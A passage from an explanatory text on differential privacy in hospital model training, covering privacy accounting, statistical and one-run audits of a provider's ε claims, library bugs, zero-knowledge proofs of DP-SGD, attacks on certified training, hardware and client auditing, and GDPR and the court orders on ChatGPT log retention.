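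One case worked out in detail is compression followed by differentially private training. On an artificial dataset of 1,000 records with 6,000 features each, non-private compression with the corrected guarantee gave better results than private compression or no compression at the same total ε. A correction can therefore be worthwhile when the preparation makes the learning problem much easier.

### Unprotected releases from the same records

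The hospitals may also publish exact figures alongside their private model. If hospital A reports 140 HIV-positive patients in January and 141 in February, a neighbour who knows that Anna was the only new patient learns that she is HIV-positive, even if the model has ε = 0.1.

Near and colleagues warn in the 2023 draft of their guidelines that differential privacy does not reduce the risk from other, unprotected releases based on the same data. The exact counts do not weaken the model's own guarantee, but that guarantee does not cover everything the hospitals have published. Near and colleagues recommend assessing the risk of each unprotected release separately.

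### Counting from the point of collection

All these leaks call for an analysis that starts with the data as the hospitals collected them. The hospitals can proceed as follows:

1. Define adjacent datasets before any cleaning. The unit of privacy should be everything that one patient contributed, at all three hospitals together.
2. List every later step that reads the records. The list includes data preparation, the choice of vocabulary and settings, training, testing, output filters and published statistics.
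3. Find the steps that handle each patient separately, such as converting units. These steps, and those that use only public data, add nothing to the privacy loss.
4. For every other step, either make it differentially private and add its ε to the total, or correct the guarantee of the steps that follow. If neither is possible, remove the step or stop claiming a guarantee for the whole system.
5. Make a separate list for the clinics' queries, including caches, logs and filters that compare different users.

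Suppose the hospitals fill in the 300 missing values and then train a simple model with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 per run. If the model meets the conditions above, the correction raises this to 0.51. Choosing the best of a secret, random number of runs doubles it to 1.02. Publishing a private statistic at ε = 0.5 brings the total to 1.52, but a hospital that counted only the final training run would tell its patients 0.5.

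## Checking that a third party keeps its promise

Suppose the compute provider trains the hospitals' model on the raw records, then promises that it used DP-SGD with ε = 1 and that it has deleted the records. No test can confirm the deletion. Copying leaves no trace in the original, so an inspector who watches the provider erase one disk can't know that no other copy exists. The hospitals can only rely less on this promise, for instance by uploading encrypted records and releasing the key to a program whose attestation they have checked. The promise about ε is easier to test because the hospitals receive the model, and the training method affects how much it leaks.

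### Estimating ε from an attack

To audit the claim, an auditor trains many models with the provider's software. Half of the training sets include a particular extra record, called a canary, and the other half are the same without it. The auditor then runs a membership inference attack on every model. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of models with the canary that the attack identifies correctly, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of models without it that the attack wrongly flags.

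Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

The definition also holds with the two datasets swapped. Applying it to the models for which the attack says "non-member" gives a second bound,

ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ)/(1 − TPR)),

and the auditor uses whichever is larger.

Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models of each kind, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The attack outputs "member" for 400 of the models with the canary and for 20 of those without it. The first formula gives ln(0.4/0.02), or about 3.0. But the attack may have done better on these models than it would on average. At 95% confidence, the true-positive rate is at least 36.9% and the false-positive rate at most 3.1%, which lowers the bound to about 2.5.

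The auditor can reject a claim of ε = 1, but the result is compatible with both ε = 3 and ε = 10, because a better attack might have made fewer errors and another record might have been more exposed than this canary. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, cite an audit that found only 1.6 when the theoretical ε was 8. The number of models also limits the ε an audit can show. With 1,000 of each kind, even an attack that never errs can only show that ε is at least 5.6, so these formulas could not distinguish a model with ε = 6 from one with no privacy at all.

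Auditors can also err in the other direction and accuse an honest provider. An attack usually gives each model a score, and a score above some threshold counts as "member". Many auditors try several thresholds on the same models and report the highest bound, although some thresholds do well only by chance. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) recalculated the results of earlier audits. Uncorrected bounds exceeded the theoretical ε up to four times as often as the stated confidence level allows, and valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% lower. An auditor can avoid the problem by using some of the models to choose the threshold and the rest to calculate the bound.

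### Auditing with a single training run

Few organisations can afford to train a large model thousands of times. In 2023, Thomas Steinke and colleagues showed how to get a bound from a single training run. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores the canaries with an attack, guesses that those with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

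With δ = 0, differential privacy ensures that the attack can do no better than if each guess were correct independently with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1. Suppose the attack makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. At ε = 1, the chance of doing that well is about 0.003%, so the auditor can reject the claim that ε = 1. By the same calculation, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.6.

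The hospitals could run such an audit themselves, because they supply the training data. They could invent some patients, flip a coin for each to decide whether to add it to the records before uploading them, and then test the finished model. The invented patients would have to look real, since a provider that recognised them could leave them out of training and pass the audit.

Recent work has brought one-run bounds closer to the theoretical ε. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a stronger attack that raised the bounds for image classifiers. In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported the first tight one-run results for guarantees with δ above zero.

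Most earlier methods reduced each canary's score to a yes-or-no guess, which discards information. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep the scores. Each score is the sum of noise from many training steps, plus the canary's own contribution if the run included it. The scores of included and excluded canaries therefore form two approximate bell curves, and the auditor can calculate a bound on ε from the distance between them. For a model with a theoretical ε of 8, this gave a bound of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier methods. However, the auditor needs the noisy gradients from every training step. The hospitals would have to get these from the provider and trust that they were genuine.

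### Mistakes in privacy software

A provider can also break its promise by accident. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ by one record, and replays the noisy values from the first run during the second. If a step that should depend only on those values behaves differently in the second run, private data have leaked into it. The tool also compares the numbers that enter each noise generator in the two runs, to check whether one record can change them by more than the program assumes.

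This exposed an error in linear regression in the Diffprivlib library. The program should have set the noise for a sum of squares using the larger of the squares of a feature's lower and upper limits, but it used only the lower limit. For ages from 0 to 100, it would assume that one patient could change the sum by 0 instead of 10,000, and would add no noise.

Synthetic data software from the company MOSTLY AI had a privacy accounting error. For some numeric columns, it ran two private mechanisms that each used the full ε but counted only one, so it actually used 2ε. A statistical audit could easily miss a factor of two, because its lower bound on the privacy loss is often well below the true value. Cebere and colleagues' tool can find such errors quickly, but only if the provider shares its source code.

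### Proving that training followed the rules

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. Shamsabadi and colleagues designed such a proof for DP-SGD. The provider would be the prover, and a regulator or the hospitals could be the auditor. The two sides first agree on the training program and its settings, such as the clipping limit C, the noise level σ and the number of steps.

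The provider then commits to the training data, which means that it can't change them later even though the auditor can't read them. For each bit x of the data, the provider holds x and a string M, while the auditor holds a string K and a secret string Δ, with

K = M ⊕ xΔ.

The operation ⊕ gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. To pass off a 0 as a 1, the provider would have to replace M with M ⊕ Δ, which it can't do without knowing Δ.

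The noise is harder to check. If the provider chose it freely, it could train repeatedly and keep the run whose noise reduced accuracy the least, while an auditor who chose the noise could subtract it from the model. The two sides therefore choose the random seed together. The provider commits to a random number k, the auditor replies with a random number r, and the seed is s = k ⊕ r. For example, k = 1011 and r = 0110 give s = 1101. The provider can't control s because it fixed k before seeing r, and k is never shown to the auditor, who therefore can't calculate s.

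A pseudorandom generator expands s into all the random choices in training. To get Gaussian noise, the program turns two uniform random numbers u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1 into

z = √(−2 ln u₁) · cos(2πu₂)

and multiplies z by σC. The provider proves that it carried out every part of DP-SGD correctly, used s for both the batches and the noise, and ran exactly the agreed number of steps. The auditor can then calculate ε from the settings with public accounting software.

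These proofs take a lot of computation. On the CIFAR-10 images, Shamsabadi and colleagues certified a model with 80% accuracy at ε = 0.18 in 4 hours, and one with 91% accuracy at ε = 0.55 in about 100 hours. Both were logistic regressions on image features from a public neural network, because proving the training of a whole network would have been far too slow. The hospitals' linear model is small enough for such a proof. At the speed measured for 16 inputs, proving a thousand steps with 300 records each would take about 25 minutes.

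The original proof convinces only the auditor who took part in it. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system whose proofs anyone can check. The prover creates a proof for every training step and folds each one into the next, so the final proof is 3 to 4 kilobytes and takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to verify, however long training lasted. Patients' groups could check such a proof on a laptop, although producing it still takes the provider a lot of computation.

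### When a certified model fails

The proof in Confidential-DPproof starts from the dataset the provider committed to, and nobody checks how the provider assembled it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the provider copies a target's record several times before the commitment. The provider then runs DP-SGD correctly and the proof is valid, but the certified ε covers only one copy. If the dataset contains ten copies of Anna's record, a certificate of ε = 0.55 and δ = 10⁻⁵ guarantees her only ε = 5.5 and δ ≈ 0.003 under the general rule for groups. Removing near-duplicates in an earlier step undermines DP-SGD's guarantee in a similar way.

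Luck and colleagues measured how badly certified models can fail on accuracy and fairness, but they did not measure failures of privacy. In one attack, a model was over 99% accurate on the auditor's test data and under 30% accurate on new data from the same population. The provider knew the test data in advance and trained the model to do well only on that data. Six of the nine published certification systems they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable to such attacks.

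For accuracy, the remedy is to have the provider commit to the model before the auditor picks the test data. This doesn't work for differential privacy, because the provider chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so the provider could prove that no two records came from the same person, but they leave an efficient version to future work. The hospitals have an easier option because they already hold the original records. In principle, they could compute a commitment to those records themselves and reject a proof about any other dataset.

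Even then, the proof covers only one training run. The provider has all the records while it produces the proof, and could train a second model on them without noise. Cebere and colleagues also point out that such proofs show only that a program followed the agreed algorithm. They don't reveal errors in the mathematics behind the algorithm's claimed ε.

### Preventing violations during training

In federated learning, the hospitals may have to run a training program that the provider wrote. That program can read all their records, and federated learning itself doesn't stop it from sending some of them back disguised as a model update. *DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the hospitals' AI chips to prevent this. A module in the chip clips gradients and adds noise, then tags the results as safe. The program can run any computation, but only tagged data may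 leave the machine, and only until the program has used up the privacy budget that the hospital set.

In simulations of four chip designs, DataGuard slowed training by less than 0.3% and added about 0.01% to the chip's area. Nobody has shown it working in a manufactured chip. The hospitals would have to trust the chip and their own system software, but the chip would be in their building, so the provider couldn't attach a device to the chip's memory, as it could with a rented TEE. DataGuard requires extra noise, because each hospital has to protect its patients on its own instead of sharing the noise with the others. It also doesn't help a hospital that has to rent its computers.

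Client auditing instead lets clients supervise a provider that trains on its own servers. Takagi and Hasegawa designed it for training with correlated noise, where a provider that secretly repeats a round with different clients could work out earlier noise and remove it. In each round, randomly chosen clients check a proof of the TEE's saved state, and the TEE completes the round only if they approve. The provider can run fake clients but can't ensure that they are chosen as auditors. If 10% of clients were fake and all eight auditors had to approve, a forged state would pass with probability 0.1⁸, or 10⁻⁸, the failure rate Takagi and Hasegawa give as an example.

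The checks add only a small, constant amount of work for each client, so the method suits millions of phones. DataGuard protects an owner even if every other participant is dishonest, whereas client auditing works only if enough participants are honest and nobody has extracted the TEE's attestation key.

### Contracts and data protection law

Most people who send data to an AI company can't use any of these methods, so they rely on the company's terms of service and on the law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation such as a hospital to have a contract with any company that processes personal data for it. The company must follow the hospital's instructions, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends, unless EU or national law requires it to keep them.

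A contract doesn't stop a provider from reading or keeping data, but it gives the provider something to lose if it gets caught. It therefore works best against a covert adversary, which fears detection. Audits make contracts more useful. If the provider promised an ε of 1 and an audit finds a lower bound of 2.5, the hospitals could take that evidence to court.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a provider may want to call the finished model anonymous. The EDPB told regulators in Opinion 28/2024 to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from it, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The board mentions differential privacy and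 tests against attacks such as membership inference as measures that can help, but it doesn't set a maximum ε.

This standard is weaker than differential privacy, which limits every possible attack. It is also less stable, because a model that resists every practical attack today might stop being anonymous when someone invents a better one, whereas its ε would stay the same.

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that personal data with names replaced by codes are not automatically personal data for every recipient. It depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without the key. Because the SRB itself could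 identify the people, it had to tell them when it collected their comments that Deloitte might receive the data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar test, based on each holder's ability to identify people, to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

Under this reasoning, a provider that holds only ciphertexts could argue that it has no personal data. The hospitals would still have to tell patients about the provider. The argument is much weaker if the provider has readable records with codes instead of names, because the medical details may still identify a patient.

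### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

A court order can also prevent a provider from keeping its promise. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including those it would otherwise have deleted, so that the newspaper could search them for copies of its articles. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The order covered even chats that users had marked for deletion (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*). The users were not parties to the dispute, and OpenAI had opposed the order on their behalf.

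OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. But the logs OpenAI had already saved under the order remained available for the lawsuit, and the company had to keep data from accounts the newspaper had flagged, as Willison (2025) noted.

In January 2026, Stein upheld court orders requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified chat logs and rejected its argument that this would invade users' privacy (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). De-identification and a protective order limit the risk, but the contents of a chat can identify its author even without a name. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in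 IP Suit*, 2026).

In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Users had to trust OpenAI to delete their chats, while the news organisations had to trust it to keep them. The court had not ruled on the main copyright question by early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

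Technical protections limit what such an order can achieve. If the hospitals had sent only records protected by local differential privacy, the provider could hand over nothing more precise than those records. If a clinic had encrypted its queries with its own key, the provider would have only ciphertexts. A TEE that erases each request protects past queries, but a court could order the provider to install software that keeps future ones. Users would notice the change only if their devices checked the software against a public log and somebody read the new version.
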